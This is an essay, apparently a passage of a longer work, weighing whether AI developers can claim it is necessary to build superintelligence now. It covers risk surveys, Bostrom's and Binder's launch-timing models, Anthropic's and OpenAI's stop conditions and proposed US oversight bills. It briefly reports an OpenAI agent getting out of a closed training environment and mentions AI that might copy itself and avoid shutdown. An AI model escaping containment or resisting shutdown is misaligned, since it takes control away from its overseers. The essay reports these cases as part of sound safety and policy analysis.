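The last column matters when inaction is dangerous. If every company has a veto, one company's mistake can stop something that everyone needs. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same curse in reverse, and suggest that some UN Security Council vetoes are examples. If a pause in AI development works only when every leading developer takes part, one developer that wrongly thinks the pause is harmful can make it fail.

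The figures also depend on the companies making their mistakes independently. If they always made the same mistakes, every figure in the table would be 10 per cent. The curse would disappear, but so would the benefit of voting, since five votes would be no more reliable than one. Real AI companies are probably somewhere in between, because they read much of the same research and face similar commercial pressures, so a vote among them would probably be less reliable than the table suggests.

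The model also assumes that an act has the same value whoever performs it. AI developers often deny this, saying that they must build a system because somebody less careful will otherwise build it first. If they are right, the simple calculation doesn't describe their situation. But each developer then also has to judge whether it is more careful than its rivals, and its own opinion on that is especially unreliable.

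### Leaving the decision to a fair procedure

Besides improving accuracy, a fair procedure means that when reasonable people disagree about a danger, the lives of those at risk don't depend on one person's estimate. Vera has no time to hold a vote, but the plant could have agreed with the village beforehand on what to do if its engineers disagree. An AI company has more time, so it could involve other people in the decision itself.

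The main objection is that procedures can reach the wrong answer. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. They admit that mavericks have often done good by defying everyone else, and *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* uses this admission against them. Bostrom and colleagues reply that we may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have been so hostile to independent action that the curse partly corrected for it. Ellsberg also gave the public information so that they could judge for themselves, whereas someone who builds a dangerous machine against other people's wishes takes the decision away from them.

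A vote also can't make an unnecessary act necessary. If cooling will work according to every reasonable estimate, Vera shouldn't vent the gas even if a majority of engineers tell her to. A procedure can, however, settle which estimate to act on when several are reasonable.

The fairness of a vote depends on who takes part. A vote among only those able to perform the act is easy to organise, but Bostrom and colleagues point out that it may be skewed, because some people who could have acquired the ability chose not to after judging the act a bad idea. In AI, such a vote would exclude researchers who refused to work on advanced systems because they thought them too dangerous. Bostrom and colleagues also imagine three agents who could carry out a project that will affect millions of people. Two of the three favour it, and almost everyone else affected is against it. They leave open who should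 vote in such cases. But if the project could kill those millions, a vote that excludes them can hardly be fair to them.

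## How far apart the estimates of AI risk and of averted risk are

Vera's and Omar's estimates of the chance that cooling would fail differed by a factor of five, but well-informed people's estimates of AI risk can differ by a factor of more than a hundred. Far fewer people have tried to estimate how much danger AI would avert.

### Who gives which number

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports one of the largest surveys of AI researchers, conducted in October 2023 with 2,778 people who had published in leading AI venues. Of these, 1,321 gave a probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The median answer was 5 per cent, but the mean was 16.2 per cent because some researchers gave very high figures. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential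 risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports that the answers ranged from 0 to 70 per cent even without the highest and lowest 5 per cent of answers.

The survey's organisers invited about 20,000 researchers. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined. He objects in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many of the questions are written from the perspective of people who already expect disaster. If many others declined for the same reason, the published figures are probably too high. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the organisers ran the survey again in 2024, but Kauk still used the 2023 answers for comparison in November 2026.

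The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, who had a record of accurate predictions, mostly on short-term political and economic questions. Participants worked in teams, wrote out their reasoning and had incentives to be accurate. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the Institute, defines extinction as the world's population falling below 5,000.

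The Forecasting Research Institute's more recent Longitudinal Expert AI Panel answered questions about catastrophe in May and June 2026. The Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* defines a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of the people alive within five years. The experts gave one estimate for a world where AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and another for a world where it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

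In February 2026, the organisers of a summit on existential security asked attendees how likely humanity was to go extinct or permanently lose power before 2100, from any cause. Fifty-nine agreed to share their answers publicly.

| Who answered | When | What they estimated | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts in the same tournament | 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 3% |
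| AI researchers | 2023 | AI causes extinction or permanent disempowerment, at any date | 5% |
| Experts on the Institute's panel | 2026 | AI causes a catastrophe by 2100 | 2% if progress is slow, 10% if it is rapid |
| Summit attendees | 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100, from any cause | 25% |

These figures aren't directly comparable, because people can lose control of their future without dying. One summit attendee put the chance of extinction below 10 per cent but thought permanent disempowerment was a significant possibility.

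Estimates also depend heavily on who answers. The summit attendees' estimates ranged from 5 to 95 per cent, but all of them had come to an event about existential risk. One critic complained that the organisers had invited people who already shared a set of views, given them memos by some leading proponents of those views, and then surveyed them. An organiser accepted that the event selected for concern about existential risk, but doubted that the memos had swayed many answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes an even more worried group, the audience at a Harvard event on the subject. Before the event, their median answer to a question much like the researchers' was between 40 and 60 per cent.

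The heads of AI companies disagree too. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that Elon Musk has put the risk at around 20 per cent and that Amodei has estimated a 10 to 25 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome. Axios dates neither figure, but Amodei's is at least a year old, since *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) also quotes it. Sam Altman of OpenAI gave Axios no number, saying only that "we are just sailing in unknown waters". Yann LeCun, who founded AMI Labs, thinks any number is a wild guess but considers an AI catastrophe much less likely than a nuclear one. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, puts the risk at 10 to 20 per cent but calls such estimates a "gut feeling".

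Agreement can also be misleading. When Kauk asked 241 language models the researchers' question, the median answer was 10 per cent, and nine-tenths of the answers were between 3.5 and 15.8 per cent. But 18 per cent of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters, and Kauk thinks the models are unlikely to have reached the figure independently. Counting their answers as 241 separate estimates would be like counting ten engineers who had only read Vera's report as ten separate sources.

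### Whether discussion brings the estimates together

People might disagree this much because they haven't heard each other's best arguments. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes how the Forecasting Research Institute tested this idea in April and May 2023 with eleven sceptics, mostly superforecasters, and eleven experts concerned about AI. The two groups read, argued and revised their forecasts for eight weeks, and the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project. The sceptics' median estimate of the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, and the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 per cent. Many participants who changed their estimates didn't attribute the change to the discussion.

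Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well. The participants also looked for questions that would be settled before 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether evaluators would discover that AI could do things such as copy itself and avoid shutdown, but they expected the answer to close only about a twentieth of the gap.

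The two groups agreed much more about the distant future. The sceptics put the chance that AI would severely harm humanity within a thousand years at 30 per cent, and the concerned group put it at 40 per cent. But the concerned group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics not until 2450. This difference matters for necessity because, if the sceptics are right, developers have far more time to find safer ways of building AI.

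Forecasters' record so far gives us little reason to prefer either side's estimate of AI risk. *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, by the Forecasting Research Institute, checks the 38 questions from the 2022 tournament that already have answers. Both groups underestimated AI. The superforecasters gave a 2.3 per cent chance, and the experts 8.6 per cent, to AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad as early as it did, in July 2025. But over all the questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and the more accurate forecasters were no more or less worried about long-term risks than the others.

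New evidence may narrow disagreement more than argument does. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 264 panel members twice predicted AI's impact on society by 2040, about nine months apart, on a scale that runs up to 10. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, so the gap between them shrank by about half. The two groups now agree more about how important AI will be, but they could still disagree about how dangerous it is. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) finds that disagreement between experts accounts for only about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounts for the rest.

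### How much danger there is to avert

A developer who says AI will protect people from other dangers needs to know how large those dangers are. The table compares the superforecasters' medians from 2022 with estimates from the philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020). Ord estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2120, a category that includes extinction and any other destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

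| Cause | Over 10% of people die within five years, by 2100 | Extinction by 2100 | Ord's existential catastrophe by 2120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% | 10% |
| Nuclear war | 4% | 0.074% | 0.1% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 0.01% | 3.3% |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.0018% | 0.01% |
| All causes | 9.05% | 1% | 16.7% |

The superforecasters thought nuclear war was almost twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity, but AI was about five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction. On their figures, a developer could therefore argue that AI might avert more catastrophes than it causes. The same argument would be much harder to make about extinction, because the other causes they considered add so little risk. On Ord's figures, too, AI accounts for more than half of the total risk. The tournament's experts gave a higher estimate than the superforecasters for extinction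 from all causes, 6 per cent by 2100, according to 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*.

All these numbers concern how much danger exists, and estimates of how much of it AI would remove are much rarer. The 2026 panel didn't estimate this directly, but its forecasts give some indication. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert sees a 15 per cent chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and a 10 per cent chance of one from AI, which leaves about 5 points for everything else. If progress is slow, the AI figure is 2 per cent, and the experts attribute roughly 30 per cent of the total risk to AI. That implies a total of nearly 7 per cent, which again leaves about 5 points for everything else.

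Combining medians this way is crude, and catastrophes can have several causes. Still, the experts don't seem to think rapid progress would make other catastrophes much rarer, and they apparently expect it to roughly double the overall risk. The Institute planned to ask about AI's benefits in its next survey.

But catastrophes are only part of background risk. About 170,000 people die every day, mostly of ageing and disease, and Bostrom's case in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* for accepting a high AI risk depends mainly on these deaths.

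### Now or never

Bostrom begins with a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. People alive today have an average of about 40 years left. If superintelligence let everyone keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which is about 0.07 per cent a year, they would live for another 1,400 years on average. Let x be the probability that the launch kills everyone at once. Launching then increases life expectancy if

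(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which means that

x < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 0.97.

On these assumptions, an immediate launch gives people a longer life expectancy than no launch, as long as the risk of extinction is below 97 per cent.

The threshold is high because the assumed benefit is large. If superintelligence gave people only 20 more years, so that they could expect to live another 60 years instead of 40, the same calculation would give a threshold of 33 per cent. The 1,400 years is an assumption about what a successful launch would achieve. Bostrom calls it conservative because superintelligence might prevent accidents and infections as well as ageing, but nobody has measured how likely this is.

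The 97 per cent threshold compares launching with doing nothing, which tests proportionality. Even if we accept the 1,400 years, it doesn't show whether launching now is necessary. A patient with a fatal heart condition might reasonably accept an operation with a 50 per cent death rate if he had no alternative. But if a better surgeon could operate next month at a 10 per cent risk, and the patient would almost certainly live until then, operating today would be unnecessary.

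### Now or later

Bostrom's later models make the comparison that necessity requires. In the simplest, people go on dying at the usual rate until the launch, while safety work steadily reduces the risk that it will kill everyone. Life expectancy if the launch happens after t years is

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt)) × 1/m₁

The first part is the number of years people live while they wait. The second is their chance of surviving the wait, times the chance that the launch goes well, times the years they can then expect. Here m₀ is today's yearly death rate (1/40), m₁ is the yearly death rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), p₀ is the risk of launching today, and r is how fast safety work reduces that risk.

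Suppose that launching today carries a 50 per cent risk, and that each year of safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk. If nobody ever launches, people live for another 40 years on average. If developers launch today, the average is 700 years. If they wait a little over nine years, the risk falls to 19 per cent and the average rises to about 910 years, even though about a fifth of the people alive today die in the meantime. Launching today easily passes the now-or-never test, but it is unnecessary because waiting gives the same people better prospects.

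In the model, developers facing a starting risk of 15 per cent should launch at once. Another year of work would reduce the risk by only 1.5 percentage points, while about 2.5 per cent of people would die waiting. The model's general rule is to launch as soon as the risk falls to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r), which is 19 per cent in this example. If people also value later years less, developers should wait longer. Discounting future years at 3 per cent a year lowers the threshold to about 15 per cent.

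Safety work may not progress steadily, though. Bostrom expects it to go fastest just after developers have a system capable of superintelligence but before they deploy it widely, because researchers can then study the actual system. In models that include this, the best plan is often to reach that point quickly and then pause for a few months or years. When the models also include safety tests, the best plan is to launch soon if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing.

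Waiting counts against the necessity of launching only if it is really an option. Bostrom lists ways a pause could go wrong, such as the work moving to less scrupulous developers or the military, or a temporary ban becoming permanent. These are reasons to compare launching with a pause that people could actually achieve. But they don't show that launching is necessary, since even a flawed pause might be safer.

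### Whose survival counts

Bostrom's paper cites a simpler model, published by Binder in 2021, that measures success by whether humanity survives. Binder assumes that a successful AI launch permanently removes the background risk of extinction. Waiting gives people time to make AI safer but exposes humanity to other dangers. The best time to launch is when another year of safety work would raise the chance of success by only the same proportion as a year of other dangers would lower humanity's chance of surviving.

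In Binder's model, if the background risk of extinction is b a year and AI risk falls at rate r, developers should wait to launch until AI risk has fallen to b/(b + r). With a background risk of 0.1 per cent a year and AI risk falling by a tenth each year, that threshold is about 1 per cent. If safety work does not reduce AI risk, the model implies that developers should launch whatever the risk, because a constant background risk would eventually kill everyone anyway.

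Binder's formula is almost the same as Bostrom's. The main difference is that Bostrom uses an individual's risk of death, about 2.5 per cent a year, while Binder uses humanity's risk of extinction. The table shows the highest AI risk at which launching without further delay is the best choice under each model.

| Yearly reduction in AI risk | Counting the lifespans of people alive today (Bostrom) | Counting humanity's survival, with a background risk of 0.1% a year (Binder) |
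|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | Any risk |
| 1% | 69% | 9% |
| 10% | 19% | 1% |
| 50% | 3.4% | 0.1% |

If safety work reduced the risk by a tenth each year, an AI risk of 5 per cent, the researchers' median in 2023, would therefore justify waiting under Binder's model but launching under Bostrom's. People who agreed on every probability could still reach opposite conclusions, depending on whether they cared about present lives or humanity's future.

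Binder also points out that people who are thinking of their own survival will take bigger gambles. A government that saw a 1 per cent yearly risk of its own destruction would launch at an AI risk of about 9 per cent. If a newly published safety technique reduced AI risk from 12 per cent to 8, the government might launch at once instead of waiting. Humanity would have done better to wait until the risk was nearer 1 per cent.

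### Objections to Bostrom's calculation

Bostrom's critics object mainly to his focus on people alive today. Häggström, who has also long worked on existential risk, finds this focus surprising in *Full speed ahead!* because much of Bostrom's earlier work emphasised future generations. Other critics argue that existing people care about the future too, as they show by planning decades ahead for climate change and nuclear waste.

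Bostrom has replied that he doesn't claim this is the right moral view overall, but that it may be part of a more plausible one and is therefore worth working out separately. He adds that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on distant generations. The paper also says that its analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. Häggström expected such a defence and compares the paper's statement of its limits to a "deniability clause". He holds Bostrom responsible for choosing to publish this part of the analysis first.

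The reply is a fair defence of exploring the idea, but it means nobody can cite the 97 per cent as the risk people ought to accept. The results also change a great deal if we give future generations even modest weight. One critic suggested assuming that people would give up a tenth of their greatest possible life expectancy for future generations. In the example with a 50 per cent starting risk, that would roughly double the wait, from about nine years to nearly twenty, and cut the risk at launch from 19 per cent to about 6.

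Häggström also thinks that most people would refuse to accept even a 1 per cent chance of an AI apocalypse for the prospect of living to 1,000. Bostrom models risk aversion by making each additional year of life worth less than the one before, and finds that this lengthens the wait without changing the overall pattern. But people might object to human extinction for reasons unrelated to how long they live, such as wanting their children to outlive them. Bostrom answers that people also care about their elderly parents, which favours launching sooner, so these concerns may roughly cancel out. This seems hasty, because dying before one's children is a different kind of loss from the death of everyone's children.

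Averages can also hide who is harmed. In a footnote, Bostrom says that x could also stand for the expected fraction of humanity that dies. One critic points out that the calculation would then justify killing nearly 97 per cent of people so that the survivors could live for 1,400 years. Those who died would gain nothing, so they would be more like the workman on the trolley track than like a surgery patient. Even when everyone faces the same risk, their interests differ. Bostrom acknowledges that old or seriously ill people have reason to want an earlier launch than young and healthy people do.

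The most important objection to necessity is that superintelligence might not be the only way to extend people's lives. Critics complain that Bostrom never estimates how likely ordinary medical research is to slow ageing within a few decades, though he says that such a breakthrough could considerably delay the best launch date and that more limited AI might produce it. His models include cases in which the death rate falls before the launch, but he treats them as variations and doesn't weight them by probability. If limited AI could deliver most of the medical benefit at a small fraction of the risk, launching superintelligence would be unnecessary even if it were far better than doing nothing.

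### Estimating a risk and tolerating one

Some of the numbers that people quote in this debate are levels of AI risk that someone considers acceptable, not estimates of the actual risk. In 2023 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson defined a "Faust parameter" as the highest probability of existential catastrophe that a person would accept in exchange for humanity learning the answers to its greatest questions. He said that his own might be as high as 2 per cent. He could have given the same answer whether he thought the actual risk was one in a million or one in two. Bostrom's 97 per cent is also a tolerance, though he derives it from assumptions about lifespans instead of reporting a preference.

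Being willing to accept a risk doesn't make it necessary to take it. If Aaronson thought the risk was 1 per cent, he might accept it to get the answers. But if waiting five years would provide the same answers at a risk of 0.1 per cent, taking the larger risk would be unnecessary unless the delay was harmful enough.

Whether launching now is necessary depends on three quantities: how large AI risk would be if developers launched now, how much delay or another alternative would reduce it, and how much background risk people would bear in the meantime that AI would have removed. Most published estimates cover only the first. But even in Bostrom's simplest model, two people who agree that launching today carries a 15 per cent risk should disagree about whether to wait if one expects safety work to reduce that risk by 10 per cent a year and the other expects 50 per cent.

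## Which standard should govern an AI developer's decision to proceed

AI developers have to decide whether to proceed while people disagree about all three quantities. Amodei has explained Anthropic's decision in two essays. In the November essay he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes it is possible to build AI safely. He adds that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop".

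### Anthropic's case for going ahead

Amodei thinks the danger depends on how people build AI, so he says the right choices can make the risks "very small". He also thinks a careful company makes its competitors more careful. When recruits choose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which then usually take more interest in the practice. He therefore expects the overall risk to be lower than if Anthropic didn't exist. But he admits that this works best for the company in the lead, and that leading also speeds up the whole field.

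In an older statement quoted by Lawfare, Anthropic calls its work a "calculated bet". It says that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it would rather have safety-focused developers at the frontier than leave the frontier to others. This argument compares Anthropic building AI with a less careful developer building it. To show necessity, Anthropic would also have to compare its current approach with building AI more slowly.

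Amodei now favours slowing down. In his September essay, he wrote that an extra year or two of work on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend) could greatly reduce the risk. By his own estimate, then, going at full speed is unnecessary if slowing down is a real option. He wants a law that would stop companies from using a new frontier model to improve its successors for the first 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has committed to only 14 days, as an experiment. Whether that is enough depends partly on whether a longer delay counts as available to a company whose competitors haven't agreed to one.

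There is some evidence that developers have a safer option than proceeding. In September, OpenAI paused training and testing of its strongest models after one of its agents got out of a closed training environment. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the company as saying that it did so "at a real competitive cost". An option can put a developer at a disadvantage and still be available. Like a state under the Commission's rule, a developer can't plead necessity just because the safer course is less convenient.

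### What would make a company stop

Taken literally, Amodei's condition is belief-relative. Anthropic will stop if it comes to believe that it can't build AI safely, whether or not its present belief is reasonable. The man who shot the nurse would presumably also have stopped if he had changed his mind.

It is fairer to read the condition as a promise to follow the evidence, since Anthropic publishes risk reports and has given evaluators access. But the two readings differ when a company doesn't accept evidence against it. People inside the company would then be the last to think the condition applied, and nobody outside could show that Anthropic had broken its promise.

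Amodei's belief that good practice and moderate caution can make AI safe is also too weak to support a claim of necessity. It may be possible to cross a glacier safely even if most people who try it fall. Anthropic would need to believe that it will probably succeed at its current pace, and that no safer course would do. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts the weaker belief without arguing for it, and adds that Amodei has to take this position because nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy.

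Still, the condition rules out the bad argument that the danger of authoritarian states building AI first is enough to make building it necessary. That argument would apply even if nobody could build AI safely. By promising to stop in that case, Amodei accepts that other people's recklessness wouldn't justify his own.

OpenAI has made a comparable statement with a different condition. In *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), its chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" but say they "would rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that makes humanity lose control of its future. They propose that developers agree on a series of capability thresholds, and that crossing each one should require "demonstrating that sufficient safeguards are in place".

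This wording is closer to the evidence-relative standard. Anthropic will continue unless it changes its mind, whereas OpenAI's principle requires a developer to stop at each threshold until it has provided the required evidence. OpenAI's position has also changed. Its *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) argued that stopping anyone from creating superintelligence would be "unintuitively risky and difficult" and might require a global surveillance regime. OpenAI now says every leading developer should be willing to accept never building superintelligence.

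However, someone has to judge whether a company has demonstrated what it claims. Constantin points out that OpenAI doesn't say where the first threshold should be, who would check that developers had met it, or what would happen to those that hadn't. Downes (2026), in a commentary also called *People must remain in control of the future*, dismisses the proposal as a fancy way of saying "there are no limits".

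### The critics' alternatives

Lifland doubts that the risk can soon be made very small, and also doubts that a pause is infeasible. The AI Futures Project thinks that making superintelligence safe would take many years of slower work. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so the United States would probably need an international agreement. If China's government were determined to race regardless, Lifland would resume development, but as slowly as possible without losing.

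Lifland therefore accepts a version of the argument about authoritarian states, but only as a last resort. The necessity condition normally works this way. In the *Oil Platforms* case, the United States' failure to ever complain to Iran counted against it. Someone who says negotiation with China is hopeless should likewise be able to say what happened when people tried it. Amodei calls for coordination with China, but he doesn't make progress conditional on it.

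Häggström (2026) is harsher in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He compares AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and says Amodei is offering to slow down to 85. If there are six more generations of models before people lose control, a 14-day delay for each adds up to 84 days, and Häggström thinks even that is optimistic. In Lifland's forecasting model, if Anthropic kept to the 14 days throughout, it would delay the full automation of AI research by only about two weeks.

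Häggström says that Amodei has other options, including giving up the project. Häggström thinks it is obvious that people on track to destroy the world should take any chance to delay or avoid doing so, whatever their competitors do. This is plausible if one company's delay also delays the disaster. Amodei would deny that it does, because he thinks the world is safer with Anthropic at the frontier. So even this seemingly unconditional duty depends on a disputed estimate of what would happen without the company.

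### A developer and a critic

An invented example shows how much the decision depends on such estimates. Suppose a developer can launch a powerful AI system now, in ten years or never, and a successful launch removes every other catastrophic risk. The total risk over a century is then the AI risk plus the background risk in the years before launch. If the developer never launches, the total is the background risk for the whole century.

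The developer estimates the risk from launching AI at 5 per cent now and 4 per cent after ten more years of safety work, and the background risk at 3 per cent a decade. A critic estimates these risks at 25, 10 and 0.5 per cent respectively. Delay exposes people to a decade of background risk and then to the risk of the launch, so on the developer's figures the total risk of delay is 1 − (0.97 × 0.96), or 6.9 per cent.

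| Option | Developer's figures | Critic's figures | Average of their figures | Developer's figures, with AI risk counted three times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch now | 5% | 25% | 15% | 15 |
| Launch in ten years | 6.9% | 10.5% | 8.6% | 14.6 |
| Never launch | 26.3% | 4.9% | 16.2% | 26.3 |

The developer would launch now and the critic would never launch. If they average their three inputs, getting 15, 7 and 1.75 per cent, delay is the best option, although neither ranked it first. Delay is still best if they take the geometric mean of their odds instead, with a total risk of about 7.5 per cent, compared with about 11.7 per cent for each of the other two options. Its worst-case risk, 10.5 per cent, is also the lowest of the three.

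Delay does well because the developer and the critic both see it as a tolerable second choice. The developer thinks delay adds 1.9 percentage points to the lowest achievable risk, and the critic thinks it adds 5.6. Each thinks the other's favourite option would add more than 20 points.

Waiting ten years is better than launching now if safety work during that time would reduce AI risk by more than roughly the background risk over the same period. The developer expects safety work to reduce AI risk by 1 point and puts the background risk at 3 points, while the critic's estimates are 15 and 0.5. If the developer came to expect a few points more from safety work, both could agree to wait, even if they still disagreed about how dangerous AI is today.

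### What each standard says about the launch

If the developer is sincere, launching now is necessary by its beliefs. The critic's figures are irrelevant to that test, however good they are.

If necessity is judged by the facts, there are no percentages to compare, because a launch today either would cause a catastrophe or would not. If it would not, it would harm nobody and so meet the necessity condition, as throwing the grenade did. Even on the critic's figures, a launch today has a 75 per cent chance of meeting that condition, but that is no reason to launch. Steinhoff's mixed standard is no easier to apply, since it is unclear what would make an estimate of 5 per cent true.

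On the evidence-relative standard, whether launching now is necessary depends on which figures the evidence rules out. If both sets of figures are reasonable, the launch is necessary on one and unnecessary on the other. That might be enough to justify force against a culpable attacker, but it falls short of what people who threaten nobody can ask, which is that the launch be necessary on nearly all reasonable estimates.

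A launch in ten years would fail the same strict test today, since the critic would rather never launch at all. But nobody has to choose yet between waiting ten years and never launching. Both mean not launching now, and ten years of research may show whose estimates were more accurate.

Even with the same estimates, the verdict can change if the developer gives more weight to the risks it imposes than to those it fails to prevent. Many people think it is worse to kill than to fail to save. Suppose the developer counts the risks it imposes three times as heavily. Launching now scores 15. Delay scores about 14.6, made up of 3 for the background risk of the decade and about 11.6 for the AI risk after it. The developer should therefore wait, though by a narrow margin. With its figures, any weight between about 2.7 and 6 favours waiting, and a higher weight favours never launching.

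On the developer's figures, waiting because of this extra weight makes the developer less likely to cause a catastrophe but raises the total risk by 1.9 percentage points. If a catastrophe would kill all eight billion people, that increase is an expected loss of about 150 million lives. As with Vera's villagers, the same people are in danger either way, and they might well prefer the lower total risk.

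Applying the threefold weight to the averaged figures changes the best option again, with delay scoring 22.4 and never launching scoring 16.2. The choice of weight therefore matters as much as the choice of estimate, but it is a moral question. A developer may know more than anyone about its models, but this doesn't make it an expert on how much worse it is to cause a death than to let one happen.

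### The burden of proof

Someone has to decide whether to proceed even when informed people can't agree on the risk. In his 2025 paper, Häggström says he thinks current AI risk is well into double-digit percentages. He accepts that others may contest this, but puts the burden on developers to show that the risk is small.

There are good reasons to make developers show that a system is safe before they launch it. Developers create the risk, hold most of the evidence about it and profit if the launch goes ahead. People who doubt that a system is safe usually can't test the version that worries them. If they had to prove the danger, a developer could win the argument by not investigating.

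The necessity condition suggests that the developer should have to show that going ahead now is better than the less dangerous alternatives on nearly every reasonable estimate, rather than that the risk is small. In the example, 5 per cent is not a small risk, but on the developer's figures it is the lowest total available. Even a 1 per cent risk would be unnecessary if another month's work would remove it. To meet this burden, our developer would have to rule out the critic's view that ten years of safety work would make AI much safer.

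A developer could object that nobody has to prove that waiting is safe. If its figures are right, waiting a century for proof carries a 26 per cent risk of catastrophe. But a developer that can't prove its case today could still launch later with better evidence, and by the same figures the risk is 3 per cent for each decade spent gathering it. The objection would be much stronger if a pandemic were already spreading and only the new system could stop it, but then the developer could also prove its case more easily.

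### Three bills

In late 2026, members of Congress proposed three bills that would change who has to prove what. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes their main features.

| Bill | Who would test models | What the government could do |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised in November | Independent verification organisations | Block dangerous models, but without binding federal safety standards |
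| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Refuse the approval that advanced models would need before release |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Government evaluators inside the companies | Set binding safety standards, block releases and limit how fast capabilities grow |

None of these bills was law on 4 December 2026. Senator Adam Schiff had introduced the MONITOR Act the day before, according to an announcement carried by Targeted News Service. Bills that don't pass before this Congress ends in January will have to be reintroduced. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won majorities in both houses in November. That may help the bills, since Democrats lead all three, though Representative Celeste Maloy, a Republican, also sponsors the SAFE AI draft.

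### Leaving it to the developer's reasonable judgement

The least intrusive policy is to let developers act on their own estimates as long as these are reasonable. Negligence law already works roughly like this. Amodei, quoted by Mowshowitz, says that a company whose AI harms people should be held responsible if it failed to "exercise reasonable care". Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that senators were negotiating a bill in September that would give AI companies a duty of care but also let the government block unsafe models.

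A reasonableness test depends on the evidence, not on the developer's sincerity. The July version of the FRONTIER Act similarly defined a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" one, such as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries in a single incident (Office of Rep. Trahan, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Under a test like this, a developer can't excuse itself by saying it never believed a warning that any competent person would have believed.

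The test is too weak, however, when reasonable estimates differ widely. If our developer's estimate of 5 per cent is reasonable, the developer may launch, even though an equally reasonable critic puts the risk at 25 per cent. With several developers, the most optimistic of the reasonable ones will decide for everybody, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse. And by the time courts ask whether a company took reasonable care, someone has normally been hurt.

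Self-interest makes this worse, because even a company with the best intentions may be a poor judge of how strictly others should judge it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine, but thinks it "takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions", since he wasn't worried enough to delay selling shares to the public. Karpf says Amodei's proposals would all benefit Anthropic. That alone doesn't make them bad, but the company has also been circulating its own bill. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, says the leaked draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and would arguably make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model.

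### Letting outsiders check the evidence

Another policy is to leave the decision with the developer but let outsiders see what it is based on. Amodei proposes that every leading company give evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's, so that they can verify its safety practices and report incidents. He compares them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Anthropic has begun doing this voluntarily, and a White House body called the SI Force has given leading developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, as Hashim and colleagues report.

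Karpf replies that bank supervisors are effective because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. He also asks who will pay the evaluators. If AI companies' funders pay them industry salaries, the evaluators will depend on the people they are supposed to check. If they earn a fifth as much as the AI company employees sitting next to them, many will eventually apply for jobs at those companies. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's auditing of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001 after an accounting fraud.

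METR's criticism of Anthropic's risk reports shows that voluntary reviewers can be frank, but not what would happen if a frank report threatened a major launch. The SAFE AI draft answers part of Karpf's objection by making the evaluators government employees whom companies must admit. Senator Schiff likewise argues in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) that the law should require all companies to accept independent monitors, so that monitoring isn't limited to the willing ones.

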